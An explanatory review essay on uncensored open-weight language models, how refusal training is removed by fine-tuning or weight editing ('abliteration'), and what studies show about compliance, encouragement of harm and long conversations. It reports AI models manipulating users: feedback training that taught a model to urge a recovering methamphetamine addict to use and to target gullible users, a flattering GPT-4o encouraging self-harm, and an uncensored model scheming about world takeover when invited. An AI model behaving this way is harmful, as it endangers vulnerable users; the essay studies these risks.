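# Whether uncensored language models encourage drug use, self-harm or violence, and how conversation length affects the harm

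## What uncensored models are and which harms are at issue

An uncensored language model rarely refuses harmful requests, either because somebody altered it after its release or because its makers trained it that way from the start. A censored model keeps the refusal training its developer gave it. Most well-known chatbots, including ChatGPT, run on censored models. Both terms are used here as descriptions, not judgments. Uncensored models have both lawful and criminal uses, and thousands of them are free to download. The concern is that such a model might give people dangerous information about drug use, self-harm or violence, or might encourage them to act. Evidence that a model does one of these is often weak evidence that it does the other.

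### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In the first, pre-training, a network of numerical parameters, called weights, learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two models that OpenAI released for download, reports that this text contained trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers have not yet trained it to refuse anything, although some remove hazardous material from the training data beforehand, as OpenAI did for these two models, chiefly for biosecurity.

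The model next goes through instruction training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a paper on detecting a model's training texts, describes this stage as training on pairs of prompts and responses so that the model learns to follow instructions and format its answers properly. Preference training then shows the model two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and trains it to favour the better one.

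Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline certain requests, and it mostly happens in these same stages. Developers mix examples of declining into the other training data, and the number of such examples can be small. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the training mix of OLMo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the full training recipe. The mix has 2.1 million examples for instruction training, followed by 150,000 preference pairs. One of the safety datasets supplies 10,957 of the instruction examples, compared with 302,406 from a single collection of ordinary chats.

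Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured how OLMo 3's answers to harmful requests changed at each stage of training. They gave requests from two standard test sets to twelve versions of the model, took one reply per request, and had another language model label each reply safe or unsafe. Between the base model and the finished Instruct model, the share of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% to 3.9% on SORRY-Bench and from 35.4% to 9.8% on AILuminate. The rates were lowest straight after instruction training, at 3.0% and 4.8%, and rose again with preference training. With one judge model and one reply per request, the measurements are rough, but the overall drop is far too large to be noise. The base model's answers were unsafe in well under half of cases, probably because much of what a base model writes is useless, and the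 finished model still gave harmful help about one time in ten on AILuminate.

A trained model can also respond in ways that fall between full help and outright refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI changed its training method for GPT-5. Training now penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards helpfulness within safety limits, so the model can give a partial answer or suggest a safer alternative.

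A hosted product runs on the company's own computers and may include an external filter, a separate program that checks messages going into or out of the model and blocks some of them. A person who is turned away often cannot tell whether the model declined or the filter blocked the message.

### What changes when the weights are public

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run privately and change. A downloaded model runs without the host's external filters, even if the user changes nothing. Developers can publish filters alongside the model, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with the weights can trivially disable them. OpenAI concedes that businesses building on its own open-weight release will sometimes need extra safeguards to match the protections in its hosted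 products.

Refusal training changes a model's weights, so its effects are copied along with them. Further training or direct editing of the weights can weaken those effects, and Casper and colleagues note that even training for innocent purposes sometimes does so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many users have neither the skill nor any reason to weaken them.

A developer also cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded about three million times a month, OpenAI could not have withdrawn the copies people already had. Independent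 researchers also depend on this openness to examine a near-frontier model, and Casper and colleagues count that among its real benefits.

### How many there are, and who uses them

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) gathered 17,104 candidate models from Hugging Face, the largest public host of such models, mainly by searching for words like "uncensored". They then used a classifier that considered which models were built from which, reasoning that a model built from an uncensored one is probably uncensored too. The classifier flagged 11,598 models as uncensored. The team gave harmful test requests to 84 of these, which answered about 69% of the requests without a refusal, compared with 23% for a set of censored models.

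About three quarters of the 11,598 models are compressed copies, smaller versions of an existing model that fit on an ordinary computer, so the number of distinct models is closer to three thousand. The model with over 19 million downloads, which Lin and colleagues cite in their abstract, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that never had any refusals to remove. Four more of the ten most downloaded models on their list, GPT-J and three sizes of GPT-Neo, are base models. The download totals are therefore weak evidence of demand for deliberately altered models.

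10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, or about 2.4 copies for each original. Most producers (61%) published only one model, while three accounts made 52% of the copies. Copies make the models harder to remove because they remain available when the originals disappear. One of the three accounts is no longer on Hugging Face, but copies of its models still circulate. Producers released about 89 originals a month before late 2025, and about 338 a month after a tool appeared that automates the work.

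It is much harder to establish how people use the models, because a model running on a private computer doesn't send records of its use to anyone. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from 2026, describes some lawful uses. The head of an AI security company named cybersecurity research and catching bad actors, and a counterterrorism researcher said that police might use an altered model to simulate possible attacks. Another lawful use is writing fiction, since a novelist writing about a murderer may run into refusals even when the request poses no real danger. As for criminal uses, the same story describes a forum user who wanted help with scam calls and got a recommendation for a tool that removes refusals. Lin and colleagues found services selling malicious code and sexual role-play, some of it involving children.

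Estimates of the share of applications that are malicious differ widely. Lin and colleagues judged that most of the 229 applications they examined on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had benign purposes, and marked 14 as built for malicious services. 10a Labs classed 25% of 1,643 such applications as explicitly malicious and 75% as ambiguous. The gap is partly due to different definitions. The 14 are all role-play or storytelling programs for explicit or offensive material, including one that imitates Hitler, whereas 10a Labs also counted tools for hacking and fraud. Method also explains some of the gap, since 10a Labs relied on a single pass by a classifier and had no human check the labels. Neither figure measures what users go on to do.

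The harms at issue here are a small part of what the developers advertise. Lin and colleagues searched the models' descriptions for declared functions and found violent content in 832 and self-harm or mental health in 237, compared with 3,446 for erotic and other adult role-play. None of their ten categories concerns drugs. But declared functions are a poor guide to how a model behaves in conversation. A model whose description doesn't mention self-harm may still respond badly to someone who brings it up.

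### Four behaviours that get confused

Suppose a man is in a foul mood because his neighbour's dog has barked for three nights running, and he is talking to a chatbot.

Compliance means giving the harmful help that the user asked for. For example, a man decides to leave a rude note on his neighbour's doorstep and asks the model to write it, and the model does.

Validating a feeling means telling the user that it makes sense. The man writes that he is furious, and the model replies that three nights without sleep would make anyone furious. The reply does not endorse acting on his anger.

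Encouragement means endorsing, urging or proposing a harmful act, whether or not the user asked. For example, a man writes only that he is furious with his neighbour, and the model tells him to tip the neighbour's bins over the lawn, which he had not mentioned doing, and says the neighbour deserves it.

Failure to discourage means answering a user who says they want to do harm without arguing against it or pointing them to help. This time the man says he is going out tonight to tip the bins over. The model replies that it sounds like he has had a long week and offers to talk if he wants to. The reply is kind but doesn't try to dissuade him.

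When a conversation concerns suicide, validation is the behaviour that people are most likely to misjudge, because it can look like agreement. Therapists use it deliberately, and *The who and what of validation* defines it as communicating to people that their responses are understandable given their situation. The paper also describes its place in dialectical behaviour therapy, a leading treatment for suicidal behaviour, which balances validation against changing what the patient does. *Emotion Regulation in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy* goes further and treats finding what is valid in a problem behaviour as a prerequisite for changing it. *The who and what of validation* acknowledges that there is little evidence on why validation works. Still, a test that marks a chatbot down for saying "that sounds unbearable" penalises a response that a good clinician might give.

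Under a written policy in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a model should respond to a mention of self-harm with compassion, refuse to give instructions, suggest a helpline or a professional, and give no encouragement. A reply can be compassionate without suggesting any source of help. *Apertus* (2025), the developers' report on the open language model of that name, lists this failure as a separate risk, "empathetic but passive engagement". A warm sentence may therefore be good practice at the start of a reply but a failure to discourage self-harm if the reply contains nothing else.

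Researchers draw these lines in different places, which makes their percentages hard to compare. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) label each chatbot message separately for acknowledging feelings, discouraging harm and facilitating harm, which improves on a single "unsafe" label. They also warn that dwelling on a fantasy of suicide or violence, rather than the feelings behind it, may do no good and could make matters worse. They define facilitating self-harm in terms of methods and guidance, but describe the same category as encouragement when they report results. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) has stricter labelling instructions, under which a reply counts only if the model suggests self-harm to someone in ordinary distress who never asked about it. Failing to refuse a request does not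 count.

An uncensored model is by definition one with high compliance, but the definition leaves open whether it also encourages harmful acts. Samuel Hunter, the counterterrorism researcher in the Michigan Public story, thinks some do, and says altered models respond to a bomb plot in a bubbly tone, calling it a great idea. This worries him more than the information itself. His worry is reasonable, but his account is an impression from demonstrations and doesn't show how often models respond this way.

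### One reply, or a long conversation

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. The model generates each reply from the context, which is all the earlier text of the conversation, with markers showing who wrote what. OpenAI gives the maximum context length of gpt-oss as 131,072 tokens, or roughly a hundred thousand English words. The input for the next reply therefore still includes what the user typed hours ago and what the model itself wrote.

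Most real conversations are far shorter than that limit. In the logs that Moore and colleagues collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, the median conversation was 14 messages long, or about seven turns. The average was roughly 82 messages because a few conversations were extremely long, and some of these people exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. Safety tests that score a single reply to a single question do not cover that kind of use.

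There are two questions. The first is what a model does once its refusals are removed, including whether anything like its own judgement replaces them. The second is how a long conversation affects a model that still has its refusals. The answers could easily differ. An uncensored model might supply whatever a user requests without ever proposing anything itself. A censored model might withhold all instructions for causing harm and still, after two hundred messages, tell an unhappy person that a harmful plan is brave.

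Researchers have studied long conversations with censored models far more than with uncensored ones, partly because hosted chatbots have enormous numbers of users who can save and share their logs. Most of the models that Moore and colleagues could identify in their logs were OpenAI's hosted ones. People who run an altered model at home leave no such record. When 10a Labs reviewed earlier research on the uncensored models in circulation, it found only a few works, most of which count models, trace who makes and sells them, or measure how often they refuse a direct request.

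## Whether a model without filters follows its own judgement

People often call uncensored models "unfiltered", as though the model had views of its own and the developer had been keeping them quiet. On this picture, a model that loses its refusals finally acts on its own judgement. The argument needs three premises:

1. The model ranks outcomes for itself, preferring some states of the world to others.
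2. Refusal training stops the model from acting on that ranking.
3. Once somebody removes the refusals, the model acts on it.

The conclusion is hopeful if the model's judgement is sound and refusal training merely makes it refuse too much. An uncensored model would then help the novelist write his murderer and still try to talk someone out of suicide. The conclusion is frightening if the refusals were suppressing harmful tendencies, because the same model might then push people towards harm they had never mentioned. Both versions depend on all three premises.

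Another, more mundane explanation is that a model that rarely refuses is easier to steer, so it goes along with good and bad requests alike. If so, an uncensored model that encourages a violent plan is following the user rather than its own judgement.

### What the defenders of uncensored models want

In his 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*, Eric Hartford accepts that public chatbots should resist dangerous questions, and he doesn't think spreading bomb instructions is a worthy goal. But he gives four reasons for wanting uncensored models. First, cultures differ, and he thinks every religion, party and interest group deserves its own model. Second, refusals get in the way of legal uses, such as writing novels with evil characters, erotic role-play and satisfying curiosity. Third, anyone who wants to build different values into a model needs to start from one without OpenAI's values. Fourth,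 he owns his computer and doesn't want a model running on it "arguing with" him. He thinks it should answer when he asks, just as his toaster toasts when he wants.

Hartford objects that a censored model decides for itself when to answer. He wants the user to decide instead, so he holds the user responsible for whatever happens next, as with a knife or a car. His objection is nearly the opposite of the claim that removing the filters frees the model's judgement.

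Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool that automates the removal of refusals, made a similar argument in the 2026 NPR story on altered models. He compared AI to a search engine and said that criminals use it as they use other tools. He is more worried that a very small number of companies decide what is acceptable, which he finds intellectually stifling. He thinks that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever.

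Both men are arguing for the user's choice. They treat the model as a tool with no judgement of its own, so their argument neither depends on the three premises nor supports them. The argument is reasonable for access to information, but the comparisons with knives and search engines don't cover encouragement. Unlike a knife, a chatbot may tell users that their plans are a great idea, which worried the counterterrorism researcher in the same NPR story.

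It is also doubtful that the values left in an uncensored model are its own. Hartford wanted to remove biased answers as well as refusals. A reader commented under his essay that refusals are fairly easy to spot but bias isn't, and suggested that Hartford might be giving the model a different bias by deciding which answers were biased.

### Whether models rank outcomes for themselves

The best evidence that models follow their own judgement comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The team wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the options in both orders, since a model may favour whichever comes first.

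They then looked for a single ranking that would explain the choices. Each outcome gets an average score μ and a variance σ², because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. The chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If x scores one point more than y and the two variances add up to one, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

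Such a ranking predicted a model's choices better the more capable the model was. Circular preferences, where a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% of the sampled cases in the largest models. When asked open questions, like which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. The results on violence are more reassuring, because more capable models generally ranked outcomes lower if an AI gained power through physical force, although a few did not. Safety training may have produced this aversion, in which case it tells us little about what models would prefer without that training.

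Later work has challenged the idea that a model's preferences follow a single ranking. Suppose a model picks tea over coffee 70% of the time and coffee over water 80% of the time. If it has one ranking, with the same amount of random noise on every item, it must pick tea over water at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports significant violations of this rule in every model and dataset tested, and they persisted when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed. This is evidence against a single stable set of values, but it doesn't quite refute Mazeika and colleagues, because their formula gives each outcome its own variance, and a single ranking with unequal noise can also break the rule.

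A model that must answer "A" or "B" will appear to have a preference even if it has none. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models that could also answer "equal preference" or "depends". On questions that asked them to state a preference, the models chose one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. "Depends" is often a sensible answer to a hard moral question, but if a model gives it nearly every time, its answers don't provide much of a ranking. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) similarly asked whether the results of surveys of models' cultural values come from the model or from the survey's design, and concluded that such surveys have significant limitations.

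The most damaging reply for this question comes from Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, because they accept the rankings and test whether the rankings affect what a model does. They repeated the forced-choice procedure on seven models and got rankings that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then gave each model writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. The outcome was sometimes one the model ranked highly and sometimes one it ranked near the bottom. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome the model had been promised.

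The models did not do detectably better work for outcomes they had ranked highly. That work won 51.2% of the comparisons, with a confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. When the prize would fund something plainly harmful, the kind of cause that developers had probably trained the models against, the work got worse and won only 40.5% of the time against work with no cause attached.

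Writing quality is a poor test of a model's values, however, because a model could write equally good essays for any cause and still let its preferences affect its advice. The advice matters more when a user asks whether to hurt himself. Zhou and Ackerman acknowledge earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' donation advice and refusals did follow their preferences. The evidence suggests that models give fairly consistent answers to forced choices and that their advice sometimes reflects those answers. It falls well short of showing that a model has a motive it would act on once its filters were removed.

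### Whether refusal training holds judgement back

Refusal training can restrain a model's judgement only if the two are related. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests whether they are by comparing patterns of internal activity in four open-weight models. Two patterns score near 1 if they are almost the same and near 0 if they are unrelated.

In OLMo-3, the patterns that distinguish moral from neutral content form during pre-training, before developers train the model to refuse. By the end of pre-training they have almost stopped changing, with a similarity of 0.999 to their final pre-training form. Instruction training shifts them once, and later stages do not change them. The pattern associated with refusal forms mostly after pre-training, and its closest match in the base model has a similarity of only 0.155. Just before the model replies,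 the refusal pattern and the pattern for judging something wrong are nearly unrelated, with a similarity of 0.10.

Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the internal activity between matched pairs of requests to see what would change the refusal. Refusal in OLMo-3 responded to a narrow signal of harm, while moral judgement drew on much more. About three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral patterns. Disabling refusal cut the refusal rate from 0.25 to zero but barely changed the model's moral judgement score, which went from 0.75 to 0.73.

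This counts against the second premise. If refusal in OLMo-3 is more a reaction to signs of harm than a restraint on the model's judgement, removing it doesn't free that judgement. The model could already judge right and wrong just as well when asked. The same result also undermines the common fear that uncensored models no longer recognise harm. OLMo-3, at least, keeps most of that ability after refusal is removed, but the ability doesn't determine what the model does.

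The swapping experiment is conclusive for only one model, and it used just 42 pairs of requests. A similar check on Llama 3.1 showed that its refusals draw on broad moral content, so the premise is better supported for that model. The sample for Qwen2.5 was too small to tell.

### Leaving an uncensored model to itself

If a model has good or bad intentions under its refusals, they should appear when nobody is telling it what to do. A hobbyist roughly tested this in 2026 with Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, and an uncensored variant that someone else had published. Each model talked to a copy of itself for up to 50 messages. The only human input was a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant and one of seven opening prompts. One prompt told the model it was completely free to pursue whatever it wanted, others told it that it had escaped its training or that its constraints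 were gone, and the darkest explicitly invited it to scheme, deceive or harm.

When given complete freedom, the two variants behaved similarly. Both drifted into a loop of blissful farewells, as other models have done in similar experiments, and the uncensored variant didn't plot anything. Their chats still differed enough that a simple program that counted words and word pairs could tell them apart about 80% of the time.

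The two models differed more as the openings became more suggestive. Given the explicit invitation to harm, the unaltered model soon raised safety concerns, while the uncensored one immediately began scheming to take over the world. A separate safety classifier flagged messages mainly in the chats with this opening. The experimenter found nothing particularly disturbing in the flagged messages and wasn't sure what to conclude, since talk of a takeover was unsurprising after such an invitation.

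That pattern fits a model that follows a human's suggestions much better than one that follows its own judgement. The opening that gave the uncensored model the most freedom produced the least harm, and the harmful talk came when a human suggested it. However, the test covered only one pair of models, compressed to run on a home computer, with their step-by-step reasoning turned off. The uncensored model was also talking to itself, and it might behave differently with an unhappy person.

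The experimenter also worried that the editing might have changed the model in ways unrelated to refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) gives good reason to take that worry seriously. "Abliteration" is the usual name for removing refusals by editing a model's weights. Fafuła compared Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B with uncensored versions of each, all from the same publisher. The models had to predict whether 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks, a task none of them had any reason to refuse. Each model made every prediction five times, so the four models made 21,600 decisions in total.

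Given the same evidence, the uncensored models bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. The gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, so a rising market doesn't explain it. The uncensored versions also used fewer words of doubt, but on a scale from zero to one, Gemma's stated confidence fell by 0.008 while Qwen's rose by 0.109. None of the models showed skill at picking stocks.

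Fafuła calls this "not liberation but collateral damage". He argues that the unaltered models never refused the task, so refusal wasn't hiding a bolder opinion, and that if removing refusal simply made a model more candid, confidence should have risen in both. Neither point is conclusive. Training a model to refuse could make it more cautious in general, even on tasks it never refuses, and the two models might have been holding back different things. But it's simpler to suppose that editing the weights had a side effect than that Gemma and Qwen had hidden personalities with opposite levels of confidence.

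The study covers one publisher's edits and one task in Polish. Fafuła also had to discard an entire run because the uncensored Gemma came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions. He found the problem only by checking the text token by token, so a hobbyist could easily miss it.

### Asking an uncensored model to criticise its answers

The best support for the hopeful view comes from Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*. They gave four small uncensored models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, 90 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and harassment. Each model answered, criticised its answer, then rewrote it. A classifier marked the first and last versions as harmful or not.

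| Uncensored model | Harmful at first | Harmful after self-criticism |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 46.7% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.9% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.1% | 56.7% |

Every model improved, most of them a great deal, so they could still identify at least some harm. Qwen2.5 often failed to identify its answer as harmful, and occasionally made it worse. In other failures, a model added a warning but left the dangerous material in place.

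Chacón Menke and Tan practically told the models what to conclude. When they prompted a model to criticise its answer, they asked whether the answer was harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal, and suggested refusing if necessary. When they prompted it to rewrite the answer, they told it to decline politely if the question itself was harmful. A model could pass this test just by following instructions. To show independent judgement, it would have to object without being asked, or keep objecting when the prompt included praise for the harmful answer, and the researchers tried neither.

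The DeepSeek model did sometimes object before anyone asked it to. It writes out its reasoning before it replies, and when it refused, that reasoning often questioned the user's intentions or considered whether somebody was testing it. In one case the reasoning included a reminder to stay within the ethical limits "set by my programming". This looks more like refusal training that remained after the edit than like the model's own judgement. Chacón Menke and Tan report these passages as examples, without counting them.

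### How approval can teach a model to encourage drug use

A model can also start encouraging harm even if no one deliberately removes its refusals. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small censored model that behaved almost entirely well in their tests. They had it talk to simulated users, who gave each reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, then trained it to produce more of the replies users liked. They repeated this for several rounds.

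Some of the simulated users badly wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and they rewarded replies that supported them. Within a few rounds the model learned to encourage them and even to offer advice on how to do it. In one scenario the user is a recovering methamphetamine addict, and the model's private reasoning contains arguments for his taking the drug. When other users were only considering something harmful, the model learned to leave out the bad consequences.

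When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded this kind of advice, the model still learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and give it to them, while treating nearly everyone else properly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to help, even when they made up three quarters of the data.

The model's private reasoning is a reason for caution about inferring a model's judgement from its explanations. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. But the model reasoned differently about the same user when his description suggested that he was independent rather than gullible, so its justifications don't seem to reflect its own opinion about addiction. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because the justifications followed whatever the training had rewarded. The simulated users were language models, and the team had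 set some of them up to reward bad advice, so the experiment can't show how often approval from real users would have this effect.

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) later studied what happens when the model can't tell which users want approval. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the reactions of simulated users, and varied the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the trained models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. For every ten percentage points of approval-seekers in training, the share of people at fault who were told they were in the right rose by three to four percentage points. Without approval-seekers, training didn't change that share.

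Asking the model for honesty hardly helped. Its endorsement of people at fault rose by 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they made no request. But when Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model largely learned to give approval only to the people who wanted it, much as in the 2024 experiment.

After training, the model was no worse at telling who was at fault. It endorsed innocent people more often than guilty ones by at least as wide a margin as before. Training had only lowered its standard for telling someone they were right. Quarrels on Reddit are very different from suicide, but the result resembles what Reblitz-Richardson found in OLMo-3. A model's ability to judge can stay the same while something else determines what it tells the user.

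### Freed judgement or easier steering

Removing a model's refusals probably doesn't free its own judgement in the way people usually imagine. If it did, an uncensored model would differ most from its censored original when nobody was pushing it, but the self-chats showed the reverse. A proper test would measure a model's preferences before and after its refusals were removed, then check whether its behaviour followed them more closely afterwards. None of these studies did that, so the question remains open, but there is little evidence that removing refusals has this effect.

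Fafuła's edited models became more optimistic even though nobody was steering them that way, so easier steering doesn't explain everything either. He suggests that this might be part of a more general shift towards positivity or agreeableness, but he hasn't tested that outside finance. If he is right, an uncensored model could be slightly too optimistic about a bad plan, which would fit the bubbly tone that the counterterrorism researcher noticed. That optimism would be a side effect of the editing rather than the model's own judgement, but it would still matter to the user.

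The user does most of the steering, but a model can still do harm by following the user's lead, even without bad intentions. A man who tells a chatbot every night that his family would be better off without him is steering it, whether or not he means to.

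## Tests of models whose refusals have been removed

Most tests of uncensored models don't include that kind of steering. Researchers send the model single harmful requests, label each reply as help or refusal, and compare the rate of help with a censored model's. These tests consistently find that uncensored models help with far more harmful requests. They provide much less evidence about whether the models encourage harm, because in almost all of them researchers ask for something, such as instructions or a piece of writing, and count how often the model provides it.

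### How often altered models help

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found a wider gap between uncensored and censored models than Lin and colleagues did. He searched Hugging Face for terms like "uncensored" and found 8,608 model repositories from 1,303 accounts. He chose 20 altered models from these, favouring large and recent ones that would still run on good home hardware, and compared them with five unaltered models on 50 requests. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%.

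A language model drafted the requests and Sokhansanj edited them. He avoided the standard test sets because people who make uncensored models may have trained them on those questions. A reply counted as compliance if it gave full or partial help, and nonsense or an error counted as a refusal. The number of parameters made no consistent difference to compliance, and some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion.

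The choice of judge model affects the results. In the *Uncensored AI in the Wild* preprint, a month before the article, the averages were 74.1% and 18.8%. The preprint's judge was a version of DeepSeek R1, which matched Sokhansanj's own decisions about compliance on only 89.0% of a sample of 300 replies. GPT-5 matched them on 99.7%, so he used it for the published article. The new judge probably explains much of the difference between the two versions, although Sokhansanj was the only person who labelled the sample. The higher figures come from the October 2025 article, before the journal published a two-page notice about it in January 2026 (Sokhansanj, 2026).

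The gap of about 60 points is between two groups of models, and only a few of the altered models were tested alongside their exact originals. The unaltered models also varied widely. One of them, a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger one, complied with 39% of the requests, while none of the others exceeded 18%.

The test provides very little evidence about drugs, self-harm or violence. Nearly half of the requests concern matters that Chinese law regulates, such as rumours about troop movements, and many others concern European rules on matters such as biased hiring. Only one request is for instructions for making an illegal drug, one is for a manipulative email urging somebody to harm themselves, and one is for ways to incite a riot. Sokhansanj gives no separate results for these three requests.

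The nearest figure is for the "harmful instructions" category, where compliance rose from roughly zero to over 75%. The category contains the drug request, the self-harm request, and a request for a script to defraud elderly people. If each of the 20 altered models answered each request once, the figure is based on 60 replies. Compliance could then exceed 75% even if only six models wrote the self-harm email, provided all 20 complied with the other two requests. The figure therefore shows that compliance rose across the category, but it isn't a rate for self-harm.

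### Twelve variants of one model

Comparing a model with altered versions of itself better isolates the effect of removing refusals. *Gemma 4 12B Unified* does this with Google's Gemma 4 12B and twelve uncensored variants made by other people. Abliterlitics, an open-source project that analyses models whose refusals have been edited out, published the comparison in August 2026 without peer review. The tester gave each model 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Another model, GLM-5.2, judged whether each response contained the requested content.

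The original model complied with 84 requests (21.0%), and the most compliant variant complied with 359 (89.8%). The results by category are more informative than these totals. The last column shows the variant that refused the most requests among the ten whose makers had edited the weights directly.

| Category | Requests | Original | Most compliant variant | Most selective direct edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
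| Chemical and biological | 56 | 0.0% | 98.2% | 17.9% |
| Copyright | 100 | 56.0% | 68.0% | 48.0% |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 10.4% | 100.0% | 76.1% |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% | 96.0% | 24.0% |
| Harmful content | 22 | 0.0% | 90.9% | 36.4% |
| Illegal activity | 65 | 4.6% | 98.5% | 18.5% |
| Misinformation | 65 | 27.7% | 93.8% | 73.8% |
| All | 400 | 21.0% | 89.8% | 45.8% |

Two thirds of the requests the original model complied with were for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics, and had nothing to do with physical harm. Without those, the original complied with 9.3% of requests and the most compliant variant with 97.0%. The overall figures therefore understate how much the editing changed the model's responses to dangerous requests. No category is specifically about drugs, self-harm or violence, so this test doesn't give a separate rate for any of them either.

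The word "uncensored" in a model's description is a poor guide to what the model will do. The twelve variants complied with between 23.8% and 89.8% of requests. The maker of the least compliant variant wanted it to help with cybersecurity and otherwise behave normally. That variant complied with 24 of the 67 cybercrime requests, up from seven for the original model, and still refused every request in the harassment and harmful content categories.

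The same person made another variant that complied with 79.5% of all requests but refused all three that asked for help persuading someone to commit suicide. He says the remaining refusals reflect the limits of the training examples, which left out several subjects because he saw no useful application for them. He thinks a few dozen more examples would usually remove such refusals. The most compliant variant also refused a few requests, including two involving cruelty to animals, and nobody has explained those refusals.

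The way the test counted compliance is also a problem, because the judge read both Gemma's final answer and the reasoning it writes out beforehand. The most compliant variant gave no final answer to 80 of the 400 requests, but the judge recorded only 41 refusals. At least 39 of the 359 recorded successes must therefore have come from the reasoning alone. That reasoning might still contain harmful material, but a user who saw only the final answer would have received nothing in those cases.

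### What the editing does to a model's abilities

A model's willingness to help matters more if the model remains capable, and Abliterlitics found that removing refusals often does surprisingly little damage. The second most compliant variant complied with 85.8% of the harmful requests and scored only two percentage points below the original on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. A clumsy edit can do much more damage. The most damaged variant lost 22.4 points on MMLU-Pro and complied with only 67.0% of the harmful requests.

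The Safety Gap Toolkit (2025) similarly found that removing safeguards raised models' compliance with dangerous biology requests from typically under 5% to as much as 95%, while their scores on knowledge tests barely changed. The original models already had the knowledge, and removing the safeguards made them more likely to share it.

The most compliant Gemma variant's performance declined more. Its MMLU-Pro score fell by 5.6 points, and it often kept reasoning without reaching an answer. This happened in 24.0% of its attempts at a set of school maths problems, compared with 7.6% for the original model. When it did finish, 88.0% of its answers were correct, almost the same as the original's 88.7%.

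The same variant also lost 14.3 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. All twelve variants scored lower than the original, most by between two and seven points. TruthfulQA has little to do with drugs, so the result is only suggestive. Still, someone who asks an uncensored model whether two drugs are safe to take together may get a more willing but less accurate answer. Researchers measuring compliance would count that answer as a success even if it was false.

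### Why a compliance rate does not measure encouragement

Suppose the man whose neighbour's dog keeps barking asks two models to write a rude note. The first writes it but tells him he will regret leaving it on the doorstep. The second refuses to write insults but says the neighbour deserves far worse and that the man should go and confront him tonight. A compliance test marks the first model as unsafe and the second as safe, while a test of encouragement would do the reverse.

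Compliance tests can't show whether a model would suggest harm that the user hasn't mentioned, because each prompt already asks for something harmful and the judge checks whether the model supplied it. Someone who writes that he is miserable and can't see the point of anything hasn't made a request, so there is nothing to comply with. Encouragement would be most dangerous in this situation.

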